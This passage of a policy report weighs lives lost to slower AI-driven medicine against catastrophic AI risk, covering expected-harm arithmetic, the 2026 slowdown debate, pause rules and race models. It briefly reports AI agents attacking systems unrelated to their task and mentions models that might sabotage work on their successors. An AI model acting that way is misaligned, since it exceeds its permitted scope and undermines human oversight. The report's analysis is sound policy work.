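# Faster or slower AI: how to compare the lives each could cost

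## The two sides of the comparison and the terms it uses

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might let researchers find cures years earlier than they would unaided. Many people who work on AI think it might also kill everyone. Anyone arguing for faster or slower AI development has to compare the people who would die of illness or age because help came too late with the people who would die because AI arrived before anyone could control it.

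*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), uses a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or roughly 62 million a year. The evidence for the danger from AI is mostly the testimony of insiders. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at around 10%, GZERO Media reported in September 2026. His former colleague Jacob Coxon resigned that month and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030 or so, as quoted in The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI*. Demographers can count current deaths, but there are no past extinctions by AI from which to estimate the risk, so a number like Hubinger's is an informed person's judgement, and other informed people give very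 different ones.

In this report, acceleration means making AI reach a given level of capability earlier than it otherwise would, and deceleration means making it reach that level later. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

### Multiplying a probability by a number of deaths

The usual way to put an uncertain disaster next to a certain loss is to compute its expected harm, which is the probability of the disaster times the deaths it would cause. Take a 1% chance that AI kills all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive:

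0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80 million expected deaths.

The 80 million deaths are an average over many imagined repeats of the gamble. In any one repeat, the catastrophe either kills everyone or does not happen. Some critics doubt that an average is the right guide to a gamble humanity can take only once.

Comparing the 80 million directly with the 62 million people who die in a year does not show whether a year's delay is worth it. Delay loses 62 million lives only if faster AI would have prevented every death that year, and it saves 80 million only if it removes the whole 1% risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faster AI would have prevented one in ten of that year's deaths, and that the extra year of safety work lowers the risk from 1% to 0.9%. Delay then loses 6.2 million lives and saves 8 million in expectation, so it is better by a small margin. The break-even point, where the lives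 lost and saved are equal, is a reduction in risk of about 0.08 percentage points. On these numbers, anyone who expects a year of work to achieve less than that should prefer to go faster.

The sum also shows that every option carries risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI, titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that everyone dies even if nobody builds it, of the usual causes and within a few decades. He likens humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. He adds that a world without superintelligence would still face other threats to its survival. He expects these threats to grow as other powerful technologies appear, and says a well-behaved superintelligence could help contain them. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that "everyone dies" means something different in the two claims, because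 people who die of old age leave children behind. How much weight that reply deserves depends on whose lives count, which is the subject of the last concept below.

### The basic concepts

A counterfactual is what would have happened if somebody had chosen differently. Every number in the comparison is a difference between two counterfactuals. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that his father died of a disease for which researchers found a cure a few years later. Had that research gone a few years faster, his father might have lived, so his death counts among the lives lost to slow progress. That count excludes patients whose illness would have stayed incurable at either speed. The same test applies to the risk. If one company slows down and a rival builds the same system on the original date, the slowdown may have changed very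 little.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Sixty-two million deaths a year among 8 billion people is an average hazard of just under 0.8% a year, but the hazard climbs steeply with age. For healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, Bostrom gives 0.05 to 0.08% a year. When a hazard stays constant, the expected time until the event is one divided by the hazard, so someone whose hazard stayed at 0.07% a year would expect to live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years. Bostrom uses that figure for life expectancy after a successful superintelligence. It depends on the assumption that medicine could keep people's mortality at youthful levels indefinitely, which is a far larger claim than that it could cure any particular disease.

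The catastrophe probability, which many writers call p(doom), is the chance that advanced AI kills all or most people. It leaves out smaller disasters, such as Amodei's worry that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The number also means little without a time period. Hubinger's 10% covers ten years. Spread evenly, that would be a hazard of about 1% a year, but the danger may well be concentrated around the arrival of some new capability. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei objects to treating AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the chance depends on how carefully developers train their systems and whether they hold back a model that looks wrong. If he is right, a single p(doom) is incomplete, because the case for slowing down also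 depends on how much delay would reduce the risk. A person who believes the risk is 20% and that delay would not reduce it has less reason to slow down than a person who believes it is 2% and that a year's work would halve it.

Discounting means giving less weight to a benefit the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's medium case, a year of life fifty years from now counts for about 23% of a year of life today. This rate reflects only a preference for sooner over later. The chance that a person will die before then enters his models separately, through the hazard rate, so including it in the discount rate would count it twice. In Bostrom's models, discounting mostly favours delay, because it shrinks the value of the centuries of extra life that superintelligence might bring but leaves the danger of dying soon at nearly full weight. It begins to favour speed only if life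 after superintelligence would also be much better, not just longer.

The comparison also depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose, matter. On an impersonal view, people who will exist only if we choose one way matter as well. The loss from extinction is about 8 billion lives on the first view, while the second adds every generation that would have followed, a number so large that it can outweigh everything else in the comparison. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view throughout his paper and leaves the impersonal one for later work, so his conclusions, which mostly favour fairly short delays, apply only to people now alive.

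### Five claimed asymmetries

Expected harm counts every death equally, whatever its cause. People on both sides of the argument say this is too simple, and they usually point to one of five differences.

1. Extinction is permanent and delay is not. A cure that comes late still comes, while nobody would be left to learn from an extinction or repair it.
2. Extinction takes everyone at once. Disease kills people one at a time and leaves others to mourn them and carry on what they were doing.
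3. Deaths from disease are certain, and deaths from AI are conjectural. GZERO Media, for one, calls the argument for extinction vague, and observes that when challengers pressed Coxon for details he offered a new virus or a hacking spree.
4. Causing deaths differs from failing to prevent them. On this claim, a developer whose AI kills people wrongs them in a way that a government which delays a cure does not wrong the patients who die waiting.
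5. The victims of delay are invisible. No one can point to the particular patient whom an earlier medicine would have saved, so, accelerationists say, public debate forgets that such patients exist.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

Bostrom wrote about the trade-off between delay and risk as early as 2003. It became a question for governments in September 2026, when Amodei published the first of his two essays and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He saw little sense in the pause others proposed in 2023, because people could learn little about how a dangerous model would behave from the weak ones that existed then. Two developments changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of agents from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in what became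 known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). In the same essay, he says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Anyone who believes both has to ask how many people would die during the extra year or two.

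Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right, as Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. The Irish Times column also supported them, arguing that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, possibly huge and hard to contain. This reasoning is close to what lawyers call the precautionary principle.

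President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown two days later, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress as split and inactive. According to The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?*, Trump thought a slowdown would give China the lead, while the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw Amodei's essay as a plan to hold China back.

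Other critics doubted the motives behind the warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and the entrepreneur Brian Roemmele, quoted in The Week, read the warnings as a sales pitch for the responsible firm. The Irish Times column lists other suspicions, including that the companies want relief from a ruinously expensive race or hope to form a cartel. It is fair to question executives about these motives, but the suspicions fit Coxon less well because he gave up his job. In any case, a speaker's motive is weak evidence about whether a claim is true.

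The companies have since taken some steps of their own. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and longest stage of its training) by at least six weeks, and that it would wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve later ones. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. About 7 million people die in six weeks, but it is far from clear how many of those deaths such a delay would cause, because starting a training run in January instead of November might not delay any medicine by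 six weeks, or at all.

Amodei still regards a full stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable. OpenAI took a similar position later the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI and proposes limits, to be loosened over time, on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The Trump administration has settled on an accord with six technology companies. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones in that account limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

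Some advocates of delay think all this is far too little. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's first essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he had been too generous, and changed the 50 to 85. The AI sceptic Ed Zitron had complained in September, in a remark The Week quotes, that nobody had substantively explained what "slowdown" means. By December, proposals ranged from a two-week wait at one company to a halt for the whole field.

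## Stating which slowdown or speed-up is being judged

Nobody can work out the expected harm of "slower AI" without specifying the slowdown, because very different policies count as a one-year slowdown. If Anthropic alone stopped training for a year, few patients would miss a cure and the probability of catastrophe would hardly change. If every developer in the world stopped for a year, both effects could be large. If a government let companies train whatever they liked but banned them from releasing it for a year, patients would wait while companies still built the most dangerous systems on schedule.

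To estimate how a slowdown would affect the number of deaths, we need to specify who slows down, at what stage of development, for how long, what the freed computing power and staff do instead, and what would have happened otherwise. A twelve-month halt in training may well delay a given capability by less than twelve months, because chips and algorithms go on improving during the halt and developers can make up some of the lost time afterwards. Estimates of the effect on patients should use the delay in the capability's arrival rather than the length of the halt.

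The description of a speed-up needs the same details. Subsidies for data centres would speed up both frontier systems and medical tools, while free computing time for medical researchers would mainly speed up the medical tools.

### Who slows down, and when

Bostrom distinguishes pauses by who initiates them. In the mildest kind, a leading developer reaches a dangerous capability before its competitors and spends its months of lead time on precautions. This pause needs no regulator and ends once a competitor catches up. It is short because the leading companies are so close in capability.

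A government moratorium can last longer and bind every company in the country, but Bostrom expects more to go wrong with it, including bureaucracy, exemptions for the military and a halt that outlasts its purpose. He would worry less about a moratorium that officials adopt on technical grounds than about one that a political movement wins by stigmatising the idea of superintelligence. He thinks it might be better in theory for a government to permit any system that meets a safety standard, but somebody would have to write the standard precisely enough to apply it.

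An international prohibition stops developers from avoiding it by moving abroad, provided inspectors can verify it. It also leaves nowhere for development to continue if the prohibition turns out to be a mistake. Bostrom also mentions a smaller agreement in which the United States and China, with neither ahead in AI, both suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

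He thinks a pause would achieve most after the dangerous system exists but before its developer releases it widely, because researchers could then test the real thing. He therefore suggests speeding up until that point and being ready to pause there. *AI breakout time* contains an argument against pausing so late. Each new model speeds up work on its successor, so the more capable the models are when everyone stops, the less time a cheat needs to cover the remaining distance. If that is right, a late pause suits a single developer with a secure lead better than it suits a treaty between rivals who distrust each other.

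### What developers may still do

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four rules that the US government could impose on American companies. The project, a group of forecasters, drew them up in about a week and calls them tentative.

1. A temporary pause. Companies must spend 100% of their computing power on inference for outside customers, which means running finished models. That leaves nothing for training, although staff could still stockpile training data and find cheaper ways to run the models they have.
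2. Minimum shares of computing power. At least 70% serves outside customers and at least 25% goes to safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Companies must publish the safety work. Auditors may struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, but a company gains little by doing capabilities research where every competitor can read it.
3. A lag. Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This slows recursive self-improvement and postpones the day when a model could sabotage work on its successor. If self-improvement turns out to be weak, the rule costs little, so sceptics might accept it.
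4. A cap on risk. Outside assessors estimate how much existential risk each company is running, and the government forbids more than, say, 1% a month.

The project considers the cap the best of the four if regulators could run it well. Fixed shares of computing power slow development most in its early stages, but the project would rather have the extra time near the end, when more capable AI could help with safety. A cap slows development when the risk is high. But it relies on the assessors' judgement, which companies will try to influence and a government could use against a firm it dislikes. A 1% limit is also high, because three companies each running that risk every month would together run a risk of about 30% over a year. The project contrasts the 1% limit with the American aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

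Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a rule about computing power fixes the dates and lets the risk vary, while a cap fixes the risk and lets the delay vary. Anyone counting lives would therefore have a fairly clear idea of how long patients have to wait under the minimum shares, but not of how much the wait would reduce the risk. Under the cap, the reduction in risk would be fairly clear but the length of the wait would not.

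The measures companies took in 2026 look small compared with these proposals. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a lag rule, about a twentieth as long as the nine months in the project's example. Its six-week delay to pretraining is an example of a developer using up part of a possible lead. OpenAI's September halt was closer to the temporary pause, but it applied only to OpenAI.

### Why a developer in a race goes faster than it would like

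At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination should be hard when both sides want it.

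*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Speed raises a firm's chance of getting there first. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained why to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026): a firm that drops out still suffers any catastrophe the others cause, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

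*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows when two firms could restrain each other without a government. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate β with its rival's.

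A firm that slows from full speed to the speed of safety gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α if it slows alone, but only (1 − *g*)(α − β) if its rival slows too, because the rival's restraint makes up for some of the loss. The outcome depends on how the hazard rate from racing compares with these two amounts. If the hazard rate is below the smaller amount, neither firm will hold back permanently. If it is above the larger amount, a firm gains by slowing even if its rival never does, so racing by both cannot last. In between, each firm does what it expects the other to do, although both would be better off holding back.

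In one worked example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is ½, so the two amounts are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. A leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. Even this small loss makes slowing alone a mistake for a firm that cares only about profit.

The models differ on what one firm's restraint can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that when one firm convincingly commits to caution, its rivals should slow down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that one lab's restraint does much less than a common rule. In an illustrative calculation, the common rule stretches 18 months of racing to 69 months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends heavily on what firms can see of their rivals' work. If a firm can develop a model in secret for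 months before releasing it, it can build a large lead before its rival reacts, and when the danger is moderate, this can cause restraint to collapse. This is a reason to have outside auditors even where nobody limits speed.

These models show that a developer's behaviour is poor evidence of the speed it thinks best, but they don't show that the race is too fast for everyone else. The firms in them weigh profits against the loss of profits. They ignore the billions of other people a catastrophe would kill, which suggests that the public should want them to go slower still. But a drug company that uses AI to find a cure captures only part of what the cure is worth to patients, and the AI developer captures even less, so accelerationists can point to a large benefit of speed that the firms also ignore.

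### How a slowdown can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. He calls them plausible but does not estimate how likely any of them is. Four could considerably change the comparison of lives.

Work may move to developers whom the rule does not reach. If they are less careful, the slowdown raises the probability of catastrophe it was meant to lower. For an American slowdown, the worry is China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and it would lose both sources. The Project adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign spies, so racing ahead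 might just give China the results sooner. These estimates come from people who favour pacing, and even they think a purely American slowdown could gain about a year at most.

Chips and better algorithms can also accumulate during a halt, because chip makers and researchers keep working. When the halt ends, developers can use all of them at once, and capabilities may jump before people have had time to get used to the systems in between. The AI Futures Project concedes this and calls the unused computing power "dry tinder". Requiring companies to serve customers keeps the chips busy, but a company could switch them to training on the day the rule lapsed. For a long international halt, the project has proposed that each side be able to destroy the other's computing power if the deal collapses. Growing computing power can also help safety. In Gan's model of risk ceilings, a lab that starts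 a year late can follow its original research timetable with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and put the rest into safety research, though it would need a reason not to use the spare power to go faster.

A third danger is that a pause could militarise AI development. Governments tend to exempt national security from their own rules, and a pause with that exemption would push AI work from civilian companies into military programmes. Bostrom expects this shift to bring more destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent work on alignment. A pause that also covered military projects would avoid the problem in principle, but governments may be unwilling to adopt one or to let anyone check that they are complying.

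Finally, somebody has to enforce the slowdown, and Bostrom fears that enforcement could push society toward totalitarianism. For a short slowdown at a few American companies, modest measures could be enough. The AI Futures Project suggests auditors with the same access as employees, protection for whistleblowers and heavy penalties. A treaty would need more, such as devices that monitor the traffic inside data centres. Enforcement would have to become more intrusive the longer a halt lasts, because better algorithms would let people build dangerous systems on smaller and smaller machines. In Bostrom's extreme case, people could build them on consumer hardware, and enforcement would mean watching everyone.

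These objections count most heavily against long or leaky pauses. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* accepts that the trade-offs are real and could sometimes make a particular slowdown a mistake. It still recommends trying hard to gain the ability to restrain AI, because even limited or temporary success could make a significant difference.

### Slowing some AI and not other AI

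The number of patients who die waiting depends on which AI the rule slows. A tax on tokens, the fragments of text that models process, makes every use of AI more expensive, including a hospital's. A moratorium on data centres limits computing power for everyone. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues that both measures, and six-month pauses in training, have significant downsides, and instead proposes capping the computing power that companies use for their own research.

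The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes that specialists work out which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks, and at what threshold. If companies crossed that threshold, policy would give them reasons to move computing power and talent elsewhere, for instance into running existing models and building new applications. *International Agreements on AI Safety (2025)* recommends a treaty whose requirements apply to development above a threshold of computing power. Most specialised medical models would presumably fall below such a threshold. Under a rule like the 70% minimum for customers, medical researchers might even have more computing power available than before.

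How far this spares patients depends on which kind of AI produces the cures. A specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins could keep improving under any of these rules. But the boldest hopes for medicine, including Amodei's, depend on general systems that can plan and carry out research, and the rules would hold those systems back. The pass-through, meaning the months of medical delay for each month of AI delay, could be near zero if specialised tools produce most of the cures and much higher if general systems do. A regulator also cannot safely exempt a large general model just because its owner calls it medical, since the same abilities would also be useful for other purposes.

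### A specification for one year

The AI Futures Project would start slowing down in earnest at about the Automated Coder, the point at which AI fully automates software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that run from 2027 to 2030. In its worked example, developers going at full speed need another 18 months to reach AI that beats the best human experts at virtually all mental work. A slowdown of one year between those two points could look like this:

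| Detail | Specification |
|---|---|
| Who slows down | Every American company that trains frontier general models, military contractors included, under a federal rule |
| Stage | From the Automated Coder onwards |
| Length | AI that beats the top experts arrives after 30 months instead of 18; the rule then lapses unless Congress renews it |
| Computing power and staff | At least 70% of computing power serves customers and at least 25% goes to published safety research; regulators adjust the shares to keep the delay at 12 months; staff move with the computing power |
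| Exemptions | Specialised medical models, and all medical uses of general models already on sale |
| What happens otherwise | The same companies race at full speed |
| Rivals abroad | Chinese developers do not slow down, and do not overtake within the year |

The last row depends most on an uncertain estimate. Its 12-month delay uses up all the time that the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up, and that estimate could easily be wrong by several months. Someone who expects China to catch up in six months should judge the risk of either a six-month delay or a 12-month delay in which Chinese developers lead for the second half.

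## Estimating the lives that faster AI would save

A common argument against slowing AI down is that each year of delay loses about 62 million lives, because that is how many people die in a year. The death count is well supported. *World death and birth rate* (StatisticsTimes, 2024) gives a United Nations figure of 62.39 million deaths for 2024, and *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) gives 63 million for 2025. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* (Schumacher, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a separate estimate of 60.1 million for 2023, about 1.5 million below the UN figure for that year.

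But a year's delay would cost that many lives only if AI were going to prevent every one of those deaths and every remedy came a full year later, so 62 million is an upper limit. To get an estimate, we can multiply it by three fractions:

Lives lost per year of AI delay = yearly deaths × treatable share × share reached × pass-through

The treatable share is the fraction of deaths that AI-assisted medicine could prevent but that medicine without AI would not have prevented by then. The share reached is the fraction of those patients who get the treatment. Pass-through is the number of months medicine is delayed for each month AI is delayed. If all three are one half, the estimate is one eighth of 62 million, or just under 8 million.

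### Why a year's delay costs about a year's deaths

Suppose a cure would prevent a million deaths a year from 2035 onwards. If it arrives in 2036 instead, the million people it would have saved in 2035 die, but from 2036 on it saves the same number of people either way. The delay therefore leads to a million more deaths, even if the cure goes on to save 50 million people over the next half-century. Those 50 million would die only if the cure never arrived.

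The result is the same if the cure spreads slowly. If it reaches another tenth of patients each year for ten years, a one-year delay leaves coverage ten percentage points lower in each of those years. That means 100,000 extra deaths a year, or a million again in total. So the estimate should use the cure's eventual coverage as the share reached.

There are exceptions. Delaying a vaccine by a year can lead to more than one year's deaths from the disease, because the vaccine would also have protected people whom the vaccinated would otherwise have infected. If researchers without advanced AI would have found the same cure by 2035, delaying AI causes no additional deaths from that disease.

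Most of the deaths caused by a slowdown would happen after it ends. A slowdown in 2028, for example, would cause deaths in the 2030s or later, when patients would otherwise have received the drugs that AI helped design. The UN expects yearly deaths to keep rising as the world's population ages, so 62 million a year will be somewhat too low a starting point by then.

### A century of biology in a decade

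The best-known argument for a large treatable share is Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. It would do a biologist's whole job, including choosing experiments and directing the people and laboratory robots that run them. He predicts that within 5 to 10 years of such an AI existing, biology and medicine would make the progress that would otherwise take the next 50 to 100 years.

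Amodei's argument rests on how biology has advanced. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new method such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress. A handful of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many discoveries could have come earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Amodei infers that a shortage of talent limits progress, and that far more talent would yield at least ten times as many discoveries. He doubts that a hundredfold increase is possible, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

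From this, Amodei expects reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevention of Alzheimer's, a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 years, and possibly a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths. He says he did not use a rigorous method to make the list. Noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease and cancer, caused 74% of deaths in 2023, according to World Health Organization estimates in *Public health round-up*. If Amodei is right about most of these diseases and about infections, 80% or more of deaths could be from causes that would become treatable.

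Niko McCarty of the publisher Asimov Press replied that biologists lack the data such an AI would need. McCarty points out in *Levers for Biological Progress* that nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it. Even in *E. coli*, the best-studied microbe, hundreds of genes still have unknown functions. Experiments to fill the gaps are slow, since copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells can take a week and human cells divide about once a day. They also fail for reasons that are hard to spot from a computer. One laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket had ruined its results.

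Amodei accepts these limits but thinks AI would gradually find ways around them, for instance by inventing better measuring tools. McCarty agrees that AI will speed up biology once experiments become faster and cheaper. They disagree mainly about how long the slow early stage would last. The history of CRISPR isn't enough to settle that, because it is only one example of a great discovery that scientists overlooked for decades. Amodei believes hundreds more remain to be found. He may be right, but examples chosen from past successes are weak evidence.

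### Clinical trials, approval and manufacture

Researchers still have to test a drug on people after discovering it. Amodei suggested in an interview that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials easier to run, argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. About 90% of the drugs that enter trials fail, and AI may well lower that rate. But doctors would still have to recruit patients and follow them for long enough to see the drug's effects.

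Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs on rats so reliably that 83.7% of the drugs that reach the last stage of trials succeed there, compared with an average of 57.8% for all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development, which suggests that having good candidates is not enough. Fractures are uncommon, so a company typically has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years to show that its drug prevents them, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

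Amodei answers that trials are large mainly because most drugs barely work. He is partly right. Suppose 2% of untreated patients break a bone each year, and a trial puts 1,000 patients in each of two groups. The untreated group should have about 20 fractures. If the drug prevents a fifth of them, the treated group should have about 16, a difference that could easily be chance. If the drug prevents all of them, a one-year trial would be convincing. So researchers can prove sooner that a more effective drug works, though they would still need many patients to detect rare side effects.

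Treatments for ageing are harder to test quickly, because a trial that waits to see whether people live longer could take decades. A quick result requires a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that reliably predicts the later benefit. Regulators took 12 years to qualify bone density as a surrogate for fractures, a delay Teslo blames more on scattered data, poor funding and an opaque process than on the science. She also cites evidence that quick results attract investment. Blood cancers, for which American regulators usually accept short-term measures, attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumours. AI-designed drugs might therefore arrive first for diseases in which doctors can see quickly whether a treatment works.

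Approval can be fast when regulators want it to be. They approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most early trials and the sponsor only has to notify the regulator. Industry leaders say this lets doctors begin dosing patients about twice as fast as in the United States. Governments could copy this system during an AI slowdown, although accelerationists can fairly say that governments could also copy it without one. Manufacturing adds another wait for some treatments. In CAR-T therapy, technicians reprogram a cancer patient's own immune cells, so each patient needs a separate batch.

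Even when trials are slow, a year's delay in AI can delay new drugs by a full year. If every drug takes eight years to get from design to patients, a drug designed in 2031 instead of 2030 reaches them in 2039 instead of 2038. But if hospitals can test only a certain number of drugs each year and already have a backlog of good ones, patients may lose nothing from a year without new designs, unless those designs would have been better than the ones in the backlog. If better designs raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many useful drugs.

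### Remedies that exist but do not reach people

A treatment can exist without reaching the people who need it. *Tracking under-five mortality from 1990 to 2023* reports that 4.78 million children under five died in 2023, down from 12.98 million in 1990. Many died of pneumonia, diarrhoea, malaria or complications of early birth, which doctors in rich countries can usually prevent or treat. Governments set a target of fewer than 25 deaths per 1,000 live births by 2030. The rate in 2023 was about 37, and on current trends the world will reach the target around 2035.

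These children need clinics, staff, medicines and money more than they need discoveries. Amodei is less confident about this part of his forecast than about the science. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and only with a huge effort by governments and charities. Some people will also refuse treatments they distrust.

New inventions can make delivery easier, though. A single-dose malaria vaccine would spare health workers from treating the same person each time the disease returned. Releasing mosquitoes that cannot carry malaria would take even less organisation, because nobody would have to reach each patient. AI could therefore increase both the treatable share and the share reached, but child mortality is a reason to doubt that either would rise to 100% soon after a discovery.

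### What AI has done for patients so far

Existing AI has produced some results in patients. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on that target. In a randomised trial in China, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of about 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by about 20 in the 17 on the placebo. These results are encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

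The evidence on breast screening comes from far more people. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer scan readings. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. The researchers did not set out to measure whether AI reduced deaths.

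Both of those systems are specialised. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, tested a general language model as an assistant to clinicians over nearly 40,000 visits and reported the results in 2025. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the assistant. Patients were not measurably more likely to recover. Fewer errors probably help some people, but it is hard to estimate how many lives that would save.

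The exemptions in the one-year slowdown specified earlier would let all three uses continue. Patients would wait longer only for discoveries that need more capable general systems, and nobody knows how many such discoveries there are. AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins, solved a problem that had defeated people for decades. Amodei takes this as a sign of what a general system could do, but it is equally good evidence that some advances do not need one.

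Bostrom expects systems just short of human-level AI to reduce deaths only slowly, because new treatments would have to pass trials and then spread around the world. He adds that if specialised AI or ordinary research produced an effective treatment for ageing, it could make sense to wait much longer for superintelligence, since most people now alive could survive the wait. He does not estimate how likely such a treatment is, but anyone who thinks it fairly likely should use a lower pass-through.

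### An optimistic and a cautious estimate

The table applies the formula to a one-year delay. The fractions are illustrative judgements.

| Factor | Optimistic about AI medicine | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths | 62 million | 62 million |
| Treatable share | 80% | 25% |
| Share reached | 75% | 40% |
| Pass-through | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Lives lost to a one-year delay | about 30 million | about 1.2 million |

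In the optimistic case, Amodei is right about most diseases, and general systems do most of the important research. Remedies reach half of patients in the poorest countries and nearly all patients in rich ones. In the cautious case, AI helps mainly with diseases whose trials are quick, and most patients still don't get the remedies. Because of specialised tools and queues for trials, a year's delay in general AI delays medicine by only about ten weeks.

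The optimistic figure is 24 times the cautious one. Pass-through, which differs by a factor of four between the two estimates, contributes most to the gap. It is also the input that governments designing a slowdown can influence most, by exempting medical work.

Multiplying averages can also hide differences between diseases. Suppose AI could prevent 10 million deaths a year with specialised tools, at a pass-through of 0.1, and another 20 million only with general systems, at a pass-through of 0.9. A year's delay would lead to 1 million deaths in the first group and 18 million in the second. Applying the simple average pass-through of 0.5 to all 30 million would give 15 million instead of 19 million. A more careful estimate would treat each major cause of death separately.

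### Converting lives into years of life

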